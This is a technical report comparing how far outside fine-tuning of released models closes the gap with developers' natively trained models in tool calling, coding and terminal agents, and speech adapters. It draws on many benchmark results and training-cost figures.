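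In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) used real tools to build a dataset of 1.5 million trajectories. They began with about 2,800 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and kept the 495 that worked reliably without login details. Five models wrote tasks, Kimi K2 rated them, and three models, including Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B, carried them out by calling the tools. Automatic rules removed failed attempts, and a language model graded the rest for completeness and conciseness.

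Developers use similar methods on a larger scale. They train models in large simulated tool environments and then apply reinforcement learning. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues note that the reports on Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 emphasise large numbers of trajectories from many domains, and offer the Toucan dataset as an open alternative. Kimi K2 generated some of Toucan's trajectories, so training on Toucan is partly distillation.

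### Single calls and long conversations

*D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares xLAM-2 with Qwen3 on several benchmarks. The team works for Alibaba, which develops Qwen3. The two model families have different backbones, since the 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 is built on Llama 3.1 and the 32-billion-parameter version on Qwen2.5.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | xLAM-2-8B | Qwen3-32B | xLAM-2-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
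| BFCL v3: curated single-turn questions | 88.8 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| BFCL v3: real-world single-turn questions | 78.5 | 66.7 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| BFCL v3: declining | 79.1 | 64.3 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| BFCL v3: many turns | 33.0 | 69.1 | 43.1 | 67.1 |
| τ-bench | 29.0 | 42.4 | 36.6 | 45.0 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 26.3 | 22.4 | 28.4 | 26.1 |
| ACEBench | 65.9 | 34.8 | 72.2 | 52.5 |
| BFCL v4: basic web search | 16.0 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 31.0 |

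The paper's main table appears to swap the headings for declining to call a tool and recognising a relevant one, so the row on declining follows the paper's ablation table and the public leaderboard.

The fine-tuned xLAM-2-8B trails Qwen3-8B on single calls in BFCL v3 but leads it by 36 points on multi-turn tasks. Its lead on τ-bench is partly due to familiarity, because Prabhakar and colleagues took the 28 functions in their new training conversations from τ-bench itself. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often reasons at length in multi-turn tasks without dividing them into steps, and they attribute 45% of its multi-turn errors to this.

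An earlier fine-tune, ToolACE-8B, did show the expected pattern. In the April 2025 leaderboard that Prabhakar and colleagues reproduce, it scored 87.5% on curated single-turn questions, level with GPT-4o, but only 7.8% on multi-turn questions, against GPT-4o's 41%. The likely cause is the small number of multi-turn conversations in its training data. Similarly, when the Toucan team trained Qwen2.5-14B only on single-turn data, the model's score on τ-bench's shop tasks fell from 44.5% to 37.0%. Adding multi-turn conversations and other data raised it to 48.5%.

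### Realistic users

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 256 conversations modelled on real user logs. Each conversation contains four tasks, and users leave out details, refer back to earlier messages and switch between requests and small talk. A conversation counts as correct only if the model gets all four tasks right.

| Model | Single call | Several calls | Asking for missing details | Whole session |
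| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 | 57.8 | 40.6 | 44.5 | 12.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.3 | 34.0 | 39.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 53.5 | 28.9 | 37.1 | 7.8 |
| xLAM-2-70B | 64.5 | 36.7 | 28.9 | 7.8 |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 62.1 | 37.9 | 34.0 | 7.4 |
| Watt-8B | 61.7 | 28.1 | 22.7 | 4.7 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 40.2 | 21.9 | 30.5 | 4.7 |

The last four models in the table are fine-tunes. Three of them beat every native model on single calls, and two are competitive on tasks that need several calls. All four do worse at detecting when information is missing. Nearly a third of the errors made by xLAM-2-70B and Watt-8B involve choosing the wrong tool or acting without necessary details, compared with 19% for GLM-4.5 and 14% for Kimi K2.

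The percentages make the gap over whole sessions look more certain than it is. GLM-4.5 completed 31 of 256 sessions and xLAM-2-70B completed 20, a difference that could partly be due to chance. GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 are also much larger than any of the fine-tunes. The two best fine-tunes are about level with Qwen3-32B, which is closer to them in size.

### Unfamiliar tools

Fine-tuning helps much less in τ²-bench's telecom domain than in its other two. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *ToolMind Technical Report*, trained Qwen3 models on 369,000 samples that combine their own simulated conversations with earlier datasets, including τ-bench's training set. Counting the Toucan and D-CORE models, seven fine-tunes can be compared with the Qwen models they started from. On average, they gained 7.8 points in retail, 11.0 in airline and 0.3 in telecom.

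Unfamiliar tools are probably not the only reason. Toucan's trajectories came from real servers, not from τ-bench, yet training on them improved results on the retail and airline tasks. Telecom tasks are also harder because the agent has to guide a customer who operates some of the tools.

Function-calling fine-tunes fail more clearly on nested calls, where one call needs the result of another. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) reports that, with one example in the prompt, both ToolACE models and every xLAM model up to 8 billion parameters completed no nested sequences correctly. The researchers conclude that training on flat sequences of calls doesn't carry over to nested ones.

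Other fine-tunes do transfer to new tools. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that tuned Qwen2.5 models chose tools with up to 25.8% higher precision on outside benchmarks. *FinToolSyn* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B only on financial tools raised its BFCL score by 3.9 points but left its τ-bench score unchanged.

### Learning the format of a test

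Some apparent failures with new tools may be failures to write calls in a new format. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) separates the two by testing Qwen2.5-1.5B on new content in its usual call format and in ACEBench's format. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning alone tends to overfit the format. This could explain why xLAM-2-8B scores zero on one of ACEBench's three parts, where Qwen3-8B scores 75.3%. A model that can call tools at all should get at least a few of those questions right if it can write its answers in the required format.

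Training data can also cause overfitting to a leaderboard. *GenesisFunc* (2026) drew its training tools directly from BFCL and therefore treats it as an in-domain benchmark. So its model's lead of 2.5 to 3.8% over ToolACE-8B on single-turn BFCL questions is weak evidence of better general ability.

Natively trained models can also lose points because of format. On the October 2025 BFCL leaderboard, GPT-5 scored lower than Qwen3-8B on multi-turn questions, at 28.5%, but far higher on web search, at 84.5%. The multi-turn score probably doesn't reflect GPT-5's general ability to use tools.

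Newer models seem to adapt better to unusual interfaces. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested nine models on different versions of the same tools. Reordering arguments or removing descriptions barely mattered, but merging all the tools into one lowered success by a median of 19 points. When one action required several dependent calls, success fell sharply for most earlier models, often to near zero, and only the newest generation coped. Most of the native models compared in this section date from 2025, so current ones may have a larger lead on unfamiliar tools.

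### Backbones that already call tools

Meta and the Qwen team had already trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 to use tools, so these fine-tunes are not pure retrofits. For these models, the released model's score is both the floor and the native score, so there is no gap between the two and the share recovered is undefined. It is more useful to measure how far outsiders can improve on the developer's own training.

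Function-calling fine-tunes can appear to produce large gains on BFCL's curated single-turn questions. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.3% before tuning, 77.1% after training on APIGen data and 77.8% after training on ToolACE data. Because Meta had already trained the model to call functions, some of that gain probably comes from learning the expected format.

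Yang and colleagues compared their tuned Qwen3 models with larger native ones on BFCL v4, taking the larger models' scores from the October 2025 leaderboard.

| Model | Curated single-turn | Many turns | Web search | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.3 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with ToolMind | 88.1 | 46.6 | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.1 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B with ToolMind | 89.0 | 51.0 | 35.5 | 17.9 |
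| Qwen3-235B | 88.1 | 44.5 | 49.0 | 29.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.0 | 48.8 | 59.0 | 25.2 |

Single-turn scores barely changed, since the developer's training had left little room for improvement. The tuned 14B model outscored Kimi K2 on multi-turn tasks but closed only half of the gap in web search, which is closer to the long tasks that coding and terminal agents do.

Outside developers can also use reinforcement learning, though it isn't enough by itself. When Xu, Wu and colleagues applied an existing reinforcement learning recipe directly to Qwen3-8B, its multi-turn score on BFCL v3 fell from 33.0% to 26.8%. They then had the model break tasks with known solutions into steps and solve each step, and trained it on the combined reasoning. Reinforcement learning worked after this, and the final model scored 63.8%. It also improved on unfamiliar tests, from 65.9% to 75.2% on ACEBench and from 16%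 to 36% on basic web search. Generating the data and training the model took about 200 GPU-hours on A100 chips.

A stronger model from another developer can stand in for the natively trained version to give a rough estimate of how much of the gap fine-tuning closes. On τ-bench, Prabhakar and colleagues report 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, 56.2% for xLAM-2-70B, their fine-tune of it, and 63.9% for OpenAI's o1. With o1 as the stand-in, the fine-tune closes 70% of the gap, on tools it had seen in training. But Xu, Wu and colleagues measured only 48.3% for the same fine-tune, which would lower the share to 39%.

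## How far does training on agent trajectories take a released model?

A released model can learn to work as an agent by training on trajectories, which are recordings of a stronger model doing similar work. Ai2's SERA project trained Qwen3-32B this way for a few thousand dollars, raising its score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in real software, from 24.4% to 49.5%. That matches Devstral-Small-2, a model of similar size that Mistral built for this work, when both use a short context window. Developers' own 2026 models of about that size score above 70%. Much of the early gain from trajectories seems to come from learning to work inside an agent program, while later gains look more like new skill.

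### From a broken repository to a training example

The program that runs a coding agent's tool calls, called a scaffold or harness, usually gives the model a file viewer, an editor and a command line. The model often takes dozens of turns before it submits its work. A training task usually consists of a repository (a project's folder of code), a description of a bug, and tests that fail until the bug is fixed.

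*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,438 tasks from real Python projects. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build such tasks, which is to return a repository to its state just before a past repair, use the original bug report as the task, and reuse the tests that came with the repair. *SWE-smith* (2025) instead created 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories by deliberately breaking working code.

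A stronger model, the teacher, then attempts the tasks. The team keeps the attempts that pass the tests and fine-tunes the released model to predict the teacher's reasoning and tool calls at each turn. Some teams follow this with reinforcement learning that rewards passing the tests.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, found a way to do without tests. They pointed the teacher at a random function and told it, vaguely, that there was a certain type of problem nearby. The teacher made a change, P₁, and wrote a request describing it. In a second attempt it saw only the request and made another change, P₂. The overlap is

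r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

or the share of the first change's lines that reappear in the second. This works on any repository, whether or not it has good tests.

### Scores on fixing bugs

*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning of Code Agents* (2026) reports an early result in which training on fewer than 500 successful SWE-Gym trajectories raised a 32-billion-parameter model's SWE-bench Verified score by 14 points.

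Later projects went much further. DeepSWE and SkyRL-Agent used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on 100,000 trajectories covering bug fixing and terminal work. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, which uses tasks from real repositories. For OpenSWE, *daVinci-Env* (2026) built 45,320 environments and selected about 10,000 good ones. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved without choosing among several attempts.

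| Project | Starting model | Training | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-smith | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning | – | 40.2 |
| SkyRL-Agent | Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 24.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 24.4 | 42.2 |
| SERA | Qwen3-32B | 25,000 trajectories | 24.4 | 49.5 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 trajectories | 29.1 | 54.0 |
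| OpenSWE | A 32B model | Fine-tuning | – | 62.4 |
| Scale-SWE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fine-tuning | 22.0 | 64.0 |

Test settings differ between rows. For example, Raoof and colleagues ran each model in two agent programs and reported the better score, which is probably why their starting score for Qwen3-32B is higher.

Shen and colleagues put DeepSWE's training at 9,180 H100-hours, or about $18,400 at their price of $2 an hour. They estimate that SERA reaches the same score for about $1,900, including data generation. SERA is so cheap partly because another developer, Z.ai, had already paid to train its teacher model, GLM-4.6.

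### Developers' models of similar size

Shen and colleagues also tested developers' models at several context lengths or took scores from their reports.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SERA-32B | 49.5 | 54.2 | – |
| Devstral-Small-2, 24B | 50.0 | 59.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 45.0 | – | 51.6 |

With a context window of 32,000 tokens, SERA closes 98% of the gap between Qwen3-32B's score of 24.4 and Devstral-Small-2's score. The share falls to 68% when each model uses the longest window in the table. Shen and colleagues attribute SERA's smaller gain from a longer window to its training examples, which were at most 32,768 tokens long. A user who gives an agent a longer context window would therefore see a larger gap than the headline comparison suggests.

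Scale-SWE offers a closer match in architecture. Its starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has the same size and design as Qwen3-Coder-30B, which the Qwen team trained for coding agents. The Scale-SWE model scores 64.0%, 12 points higher than Qwen3-Coder-30B, so the share recovered is about 1.4. But Qwen3-Coder-30B dates from 2025, and outsiders in 2026 had better teacher models. Measured against the Qwen team's newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a published score of 73.4%, the share is about 0.8, although that model also has a newer backbone.

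Outsiders get worse results when they start from a model without the developer's fine-tuning. As a starting point for its own method, *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) trained the pretrained version of GLM-4.5-Air on successful Kimi K2 trajectories, and the resulting model scored 35.2%. Z.ai's finished GLM-4.5-Air, built from the same pretrained weights, scored 57.4% in Shen and colleagues' tests. The two tests used different agent programs. The outsiders also had only about 2,400 tasks, so a bigger effort would probably do better. Still, SERA and most of the other projects benefit from starting with a model that its developer has already taught to reason and use tools.

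The choice of backbone matters even more across model generations. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports 74.4% for Qwen3.5-27B and 76.2% for Qwen3.6-27B. The Qwen3 retrofits above all score well below both, but outsiders can also download these newer models and use them as a starting point.

### One attempt or several

Some well-known scores are not comparable with SERA's because they come from systems that make several attempts. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a project with 8,100 environments, reports 51% on SWE-bench Verified, but its system generates many candidate repairs and uses tests and a trained verifier to pick one. Pan and colleagues' 32.0% also relies on a verifier.

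A related measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so it can be far higher than the score for one attempt. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, Qwen3.5-27B solves 47.4% of tasks with one attempt and 66.1% with two. A fair comparison of retrofitted and native models therefore gives both the same number of attempts.

Even single-attempt scores vary from one training run to the next. Shen and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points across 78 experimental conditions with three runs each. They note that many published improvements in this field are only 1 to 3 points and are often based on a single run.

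### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-reviewed tasks from 12 public Python projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It had examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those (16% of the whole set) had tests that reject working solutions. It also found that models had been trained on tasks from the benchmark and their solutions.

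Other groups found more problems with SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed", and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) excluded two SWE-bench Verified tasks because an empty answer passes their tests. SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, has also needed repairs. Its first version had 731 public tasks and its second has 642. The same paper left out four of the 642 because their official solutions failed in its setup.

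Faulty tests matter less for models that solve half the tasks than for the highest-scoring models. The effect of exposure to solutions during training is harder to judge. A retrofit inherits whatever its backbone has memorised, so exposure raises scores both before and after fine-tuning, and comparing the two removes some of the effect. But exposure could distort comparisons between generations if newer models have seen more of the solutions.

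Other tests suggest that the newer models' lead is mostly real. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that Qwen3.5-27B leads Qwen3-Coder-30B by 23 points on SWE-bench Verified, 20 on SWE-bench Pro and 34 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If memorised solutions explained most of the lead on SWE-bench Verified, the lead should be much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

### Work at a command line

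Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks, such as compiling software, configuring a system or training a small model. Its standard agent program, Terminus 2, gives the model a terminal as its only tool. The model must reply in a fixed format that includes its analysis, plan and keystrokes.

Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia built the largest retrofit for this work, described in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*. They turned about 226,000 existing maths, coding and repair problems into terminal tasks and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write new ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the teacher, and its attempts at the new tasks supplied another 264,000 trajectories. The resulting Nemotron-Terminal models start from Qwen3.

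*Terminal-World* (2026) reports a higher score from only 5,700 trajectories. Its team generated tasks from descriptions of skills that agents use.

| Model | Type | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | Starting model | 3.4 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent 32B | Retrofit | 26.2 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | Retrofit | 27.4 |
| Terminal-World-32B | Retrofit | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Native | 23.9 |
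| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Native, Nvidia's teacher | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Native | 41.6 |

The retrofits beat the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B in this table, but the result depends on the agent program. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports 35.7% for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 50.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, in runs that it calls unconstrained. These scores are about 12 and 9 points higher than the ones used here, differences as large as many gains from training. Nemotron-Terminal-32B closes 63% of the gap if the native score is Qwen3.5-27B's lower, published one, and 51% if it is the higher one.

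Terminal-Bench has also had errors, and version 2.1 corrects 28 of the 89 tasks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) therefore compares scores only between models tested on the same version.

Developers train for terminal work in much the same way. Nvidia trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on synthetic terminal trajectories, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote some of the tasks. Wu and colleagues, most of them on the Qwen team, reconstructed 37,300 environments by replaying the file changes recorded in public trajectories from other people's agents. They had another agent fill in missing files and wrote new tasks for the environments. Training Qwen3.5-27B on a stronger Qwen model's solutions added 11.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Training on new solutions from these environments worked far better than training on the original recordings. The Qwen team's own released model therefore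 still had considerable room to improve through this kind of training.

Reinforcement learning adds less to a strong model than to a weak one. *SETA* (2026) reports that this training raised Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.6% to 12%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 40% to 43%, with an uncertainty of 2.5 points.

### New skill or a familiar skill in a new format

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to operate an agent program, a little data should produce a large jump in scores, and the quality of the solutions in that data should hardly matter. If it teaches new skill, scores should keep rising with more and better data.

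Shen and colleagues' data-scaling results show some of each. With GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, Qwen3-32B scored as follows on SWE-bench Verified:

| Trajectories | Score | Cost of data and training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.4 | – |
| 400 | 33.5 | $75 |
| 1,500 | 38.9 | $280 |
| 7,400 | 44.0 | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6 | $2,987 |

The first 400 trajectories, 2.5% of the total, produced 41% of the gain. Four hundred examples seem too few to teach much programming, but they could easily teach a model when to open a file and how to submit its work. The team fitted the curve

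y = c − a · x^(−b)

where y is the score, x the cost and a, b and c fitted constants. The limit c is about 70%, but that is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

The solutions didn't have to be right, either. In SERA's trials with up to 7,400 trajectories, attempts that shared no lines with the first change (r = 0) were as useful for training as perfect matches. Pi and colleagues found that the 8B model scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench when they kept failed attempts in the training data and 5.1% when they discarded them. Discarding them also removed two thirds of the data, which may explain part of the difference.

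Before terminal training, the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 2.5%, 4.0% and 3.4%. Afterwards they scored 13.0%, 20.2% and 27.4%. The largest model's greater ability barely showed in its score until it had learned to work in the terminal. Even after training, the 32B model still scored zero on the 11 tasks in mathematics and scientific computing.

Experiments with reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of training tasks for an 8B model that had already been fine-tuned on some trajectories. The best source, a set of short programming puzzles with no repository to search, raised the model's score on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 23.7% to 35.7%. SWE-smith's realistic repairs raised it only to 24.3%. According to the team, the model replaced long loops of searching and thinking with a short routine of exploring,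 editing and submitting. Without the earlier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning didn't help on these tasks, presumably because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes.

The most direct test is to run the model without the agent program. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), the SWE-smith team's 32B model had to write missing methods in Django, a Python web framework. It succeeded on 39.6% of tasks as an agent with ten steps, 63.5% with 75 steps and 66.6% when it answered directly, without the agent program. The researchers indicate that the untuned model does about as well when it answers directly. Fine-tuning therefore helped inside the agent program, but the model could already write the code. The 7B version scored 24.5% as an agent and only 5.9% without the program, so it may have come to depend on the format.

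Other results are hard to explain by format alone. OpenSWE's scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, with no sign of levelling off. Raoof and colleagues found that more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping after about 32,000 trajectories, but that rewording some of the tasks kept scores rising up to 100,000.

Repository-specific training gives the clearest evidence that a model gains new knowledge from trajectories. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 8,000 trajectories from Django alone, and it solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, about the same as its teacher's 51.2%. Training on even 16,000 general trajectories did not match the teacher. Both models could already use the agent program, so the Django version must have learned something about Django itself.

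### What makes a good teacher

A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on trajectories from five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the benchmarks but produced the weakest student, which scored 21.7% on the SWE-bench tasks. Kimi K2.5's student scored 33.3% and GLM-4.7's student scored 28.0%.

Hidden reasoning may be the cause, since Shen and colleagues point out that companies often withhold their models' full reasoning. When they removed the reasoning from 4,200 GLM-4.5-Air trajectories and left only the tool calls, the student scored 23.0% instead of 41.0%, slightly below Qwen3-32B's score before training. This is also evidence against the explanation that the student simply learns the format, because the tool calls alone show the format. But training on answers without reasoning can teach a model to stop reasoning,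 as happened in the first stage of training the GLM-5.2 vision adapter.

Teacher strength matters more once the student has plenty of data. Students of GLM-4.5-Air and the stronger GLM-4.6 performed equally well with small and medium amounts of data, but GLM-4.6's student did better with larger amounts. Students trained on general data also remain below their teachers. SERA-32B scores 49.5%, compared with 60.8% for GLM-4.6, and Nemotron-Terminal-32B scores 11 points below DeepSeek-V3.2. An outsider who relies on distillation is therefore limited by the best teacher whose reasoning is available.

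### Other agent programs and other tasks

Fine-tuned agents often work less well in a program they weren't trained in. SERA was trained on trajectories from SWE-agent, and Shen and colleagues warn that even small differences in formatting lower its performance. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, SERA tried to call a submit tool that doesn't exist there. Shen and colleagues wrote a translation layer to convert the tool calls, so a user can fix much of this problem without further training.

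Some of the training carries over to an agent framework the model has never used. *DCAS* (2026) tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on Claude Code trajectories, and the model's score in mini-swe-agent, which was new to it, rose from 35.4% to 39.2%. Qwen3-Coder-30B was already an agent model, so it had less of the basic format left to learn.

Transfer between kinds of work depends on the training mixture. Raoof and colleagues tested several versions of Qwen3-32B on tasks outside their usual training.

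| Test | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE | SERA | Nemotron-Terminal | OpenThoughts-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| Function calling (from BFCL) | 68.3 | 77.2 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 85.9 |
| Medical records | 6.8 | 8.7 | 15.6 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| General assistant tasks | 9.7 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
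| Financial research | 9.3 | 10.0 | 17.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 |

DeepSWE and SERA, which specialise in repairing code, improved little or not at all on terminal tasks. The two models with broader training improved on medical and financial tasks that Raoof and colleagues did not use when choosing their data. Those tasks may also run through a terminal, in which case the models needed fewer new skills than the change of subject implies. A developer who tested a released model with only one agent program and one kind of task could therefore miss most of the gain from trajectory training.

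## Do speech adapters match native voice models?

The best speech adapters come within a few points of the best native voice models at answering spoken questions. On VoiceBench, a collection of such questions, Ultravox, an adapter on the open-weight text model GLM 4.6, scores 90.8, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 93.1. Ultravox seems to work mainly by recovering the words, with little sign that it uses tone of voice. In live conversation, where both sides can talk at once, retrofits compete with open native models but remain well behind closed ones from OpenAI and Google.

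### One spoken question, three designs

Suppose a passenger at a noisy station says sarcastically, "Great, another delay. When is the next train?"

The oldest design for voice assistants chains three programs. A speech recogniser, such as OpenAI's Whisper, turns the recording into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. If a speaker says "great" sarcastically, the language model receives the word without the tone. An announcement in the background may also garble the text. A simple chain starts only after the speaker has finished, and the delays of the three programs then add up.

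An adapter instead feeds an audio encoder's output into a released language model, much as a projector does for images. The encoder's vectors can carry the sarcasm and the announcement, but the language model must learn to use them. Ultravox outputs only text, so it still needs a speech synthesiser.

The third design trains a model on speech tokens at scale. Moshi, from the French lab Kyutai, uses a codec (a network that compresses sound) that outputs eight codes for every 80 milliseconds. Moshi predicts codes for both speakers along with its own text, so it can process an interruption while it is talking. Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models combine an encoder with speech tokens. A "thinker" writes the reply as text, and a "talker" turns it into speech codes. The talker also receives information from the audio, so the passenger's tone can affect how the reply sounds.

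Developers measure delay differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable. The *Model Card for Ultravox* gives about 150 milliseconds to the first text token for version 0.5 with a 70-billion-parameter backbone, before any speech synthesis. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives a theoretical 234 milliseconds to the first sound. *HiThink Turn* (2026) reports 625 milliseconds for a complete chain. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports 1.12 to 2.33 seconds for OpenAI's native GPT-Realtime-2, depending on how much it reasons, so a chain can be faster than a native model.

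### Hours of audio and cost

Ultravox's developer freezes the language model and trains the adapter by distillation, which moves the model's predictions from audio closer to those it makes from the written text. The training data are recordings with transcripts, plus continuations generated by Llama 3.1 8B. An early version used about 10,000 hours of audio. Training version 0.4 took two to three hours on eight H100 chips, or $48 to $72 at $3 per chip per hour.

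Developers use far more training audio. Moshi's training included 7 million hours, according to *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes using 40 million hours for the audio encoder alone, about 2 trillion audio tokens in the main stage that followed, and over 20 million hours for the talker.

Moshi and Qwen3.5-Omni both started from pretrained text models, so here too any gap reflects resources more than when speech was added. Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which makes it a retrofit under this report's definition, though people often class it with native models.

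### Answering spoken questions

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduced the usual test of voice assistants. The test combines nine datasets, including open-ended requests, exam questions, reasoning puzzles and harmful requests that a model should refuse.

| System | Design | VoiceBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Native | 93.1 |
| Ultravox on GLM 4.6, reasoning | Adapter | 90.8 |
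| Whisper and GPT-4o | Chain | 87.8 |
| Ultravox on GLM 4.6, no reasoning | Adapter | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Native | 86.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | Retrofit with speech output | 76.9 |
| Whisper (turbo) and Llama 3.1 8B | Chain | 76.1 |
| Ultravox 0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B | Adapter | 74.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | Adapter with speech output | 55.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Adapter with speech output | 41.1 |
| Moshi | Native | 29.5 |

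The top two scores come from the developers, and Ultravox's developer used a prompt that told the model how to finish multiple-choice answers.

The chains are hard to beat. GPT-4o-Audio scores a point lower than a chain that gives Whisper's transcripts to GPT-4o. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, Ultravox scores 1.2 points lower than the chain that uses the turbo version of Whisper. It does slightly better than that chain on all three sets of open-ended requests but scores eight points lower on the main set of exam questions. On those questions, Freeze-Omni, LLaMA-Omni and Moshi score between 24% and 29%, close to what guessing would score.

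The choice of language model matters more than whether a voice model uses an adapter or is trained natively. The *Model Card for Ultravox* for version 0.6 lists scores on Big Bench Audio, a set of reasoning puzzles read aloud, of 69.7% with Llama 3.1 8B and 85.5% with Llama 3.3 70B. The card for version 0.7, which uses GLM 4.6, lists 91.8% without reasoning and 97.0% with it. Moshi was trained on millions of hours of audio, but this did not make up for its weaker language model.

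*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested whether Ultravox behaves like a chain by comparing it on each example with Whisper followed by the same Llama 3.1 8B. On sorting news stories by topic, the two systems' agreement was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in 81% of those shared errors both had recovered the words correctly. Using the logit lens, Billa also found words from the transcript inside Ultravox's language model, which needed this text information to answer.

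Chains are more robust to noise than models that take audio directly. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Billa's strongest chain lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points across the tasks that depend only on words. On two of those tasks, the models that take audio directly lost 3.9 to 12.7 points. One of them was Google's natively trained Gemini 2.0 Flash, so native training doesn't guarantee robustness. However, *PolySpeech-100* reports that open models with direct audio input beat chains on heavy dialects.

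Native models may still recognise words more accurately. On LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook readings, Ultravox with GLM 4.6 gets 2.3% of words wrong, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus gets 1.1% wrong on the easier part and 2.2% on the harder part. More data can narrow such gaps. Extra Hindi recordings helped cut Ultravox's Hindi error rate with Llama 3.1 8B from 29.7% to 10.3%. For clear speech in a language with plenty of training data, an adapter is close to native quality.

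### Why accuracy drops when a question is spoken

Models often answer a question less accurately when it is spoken than when it is written. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found this drop in four models with quite different designs. Hsu, Tian and colleagues measured it for Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier native model from Alibaba, in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026).

| Input to the language model | Exam questions | Reasoning puzzles |
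| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Speech | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Text from a speech recogniser | 59.2 | 67.4 |

Misheard words can't explain most of the drop on the puzzles, because the speech recogniser's imperfect transcripts produced better answers than the speech did. On the exam questions, the transcripts produced the worst answers, but Hsu and colleagues could not separate the effect of recognition errors from that of changes in the questions' layout.

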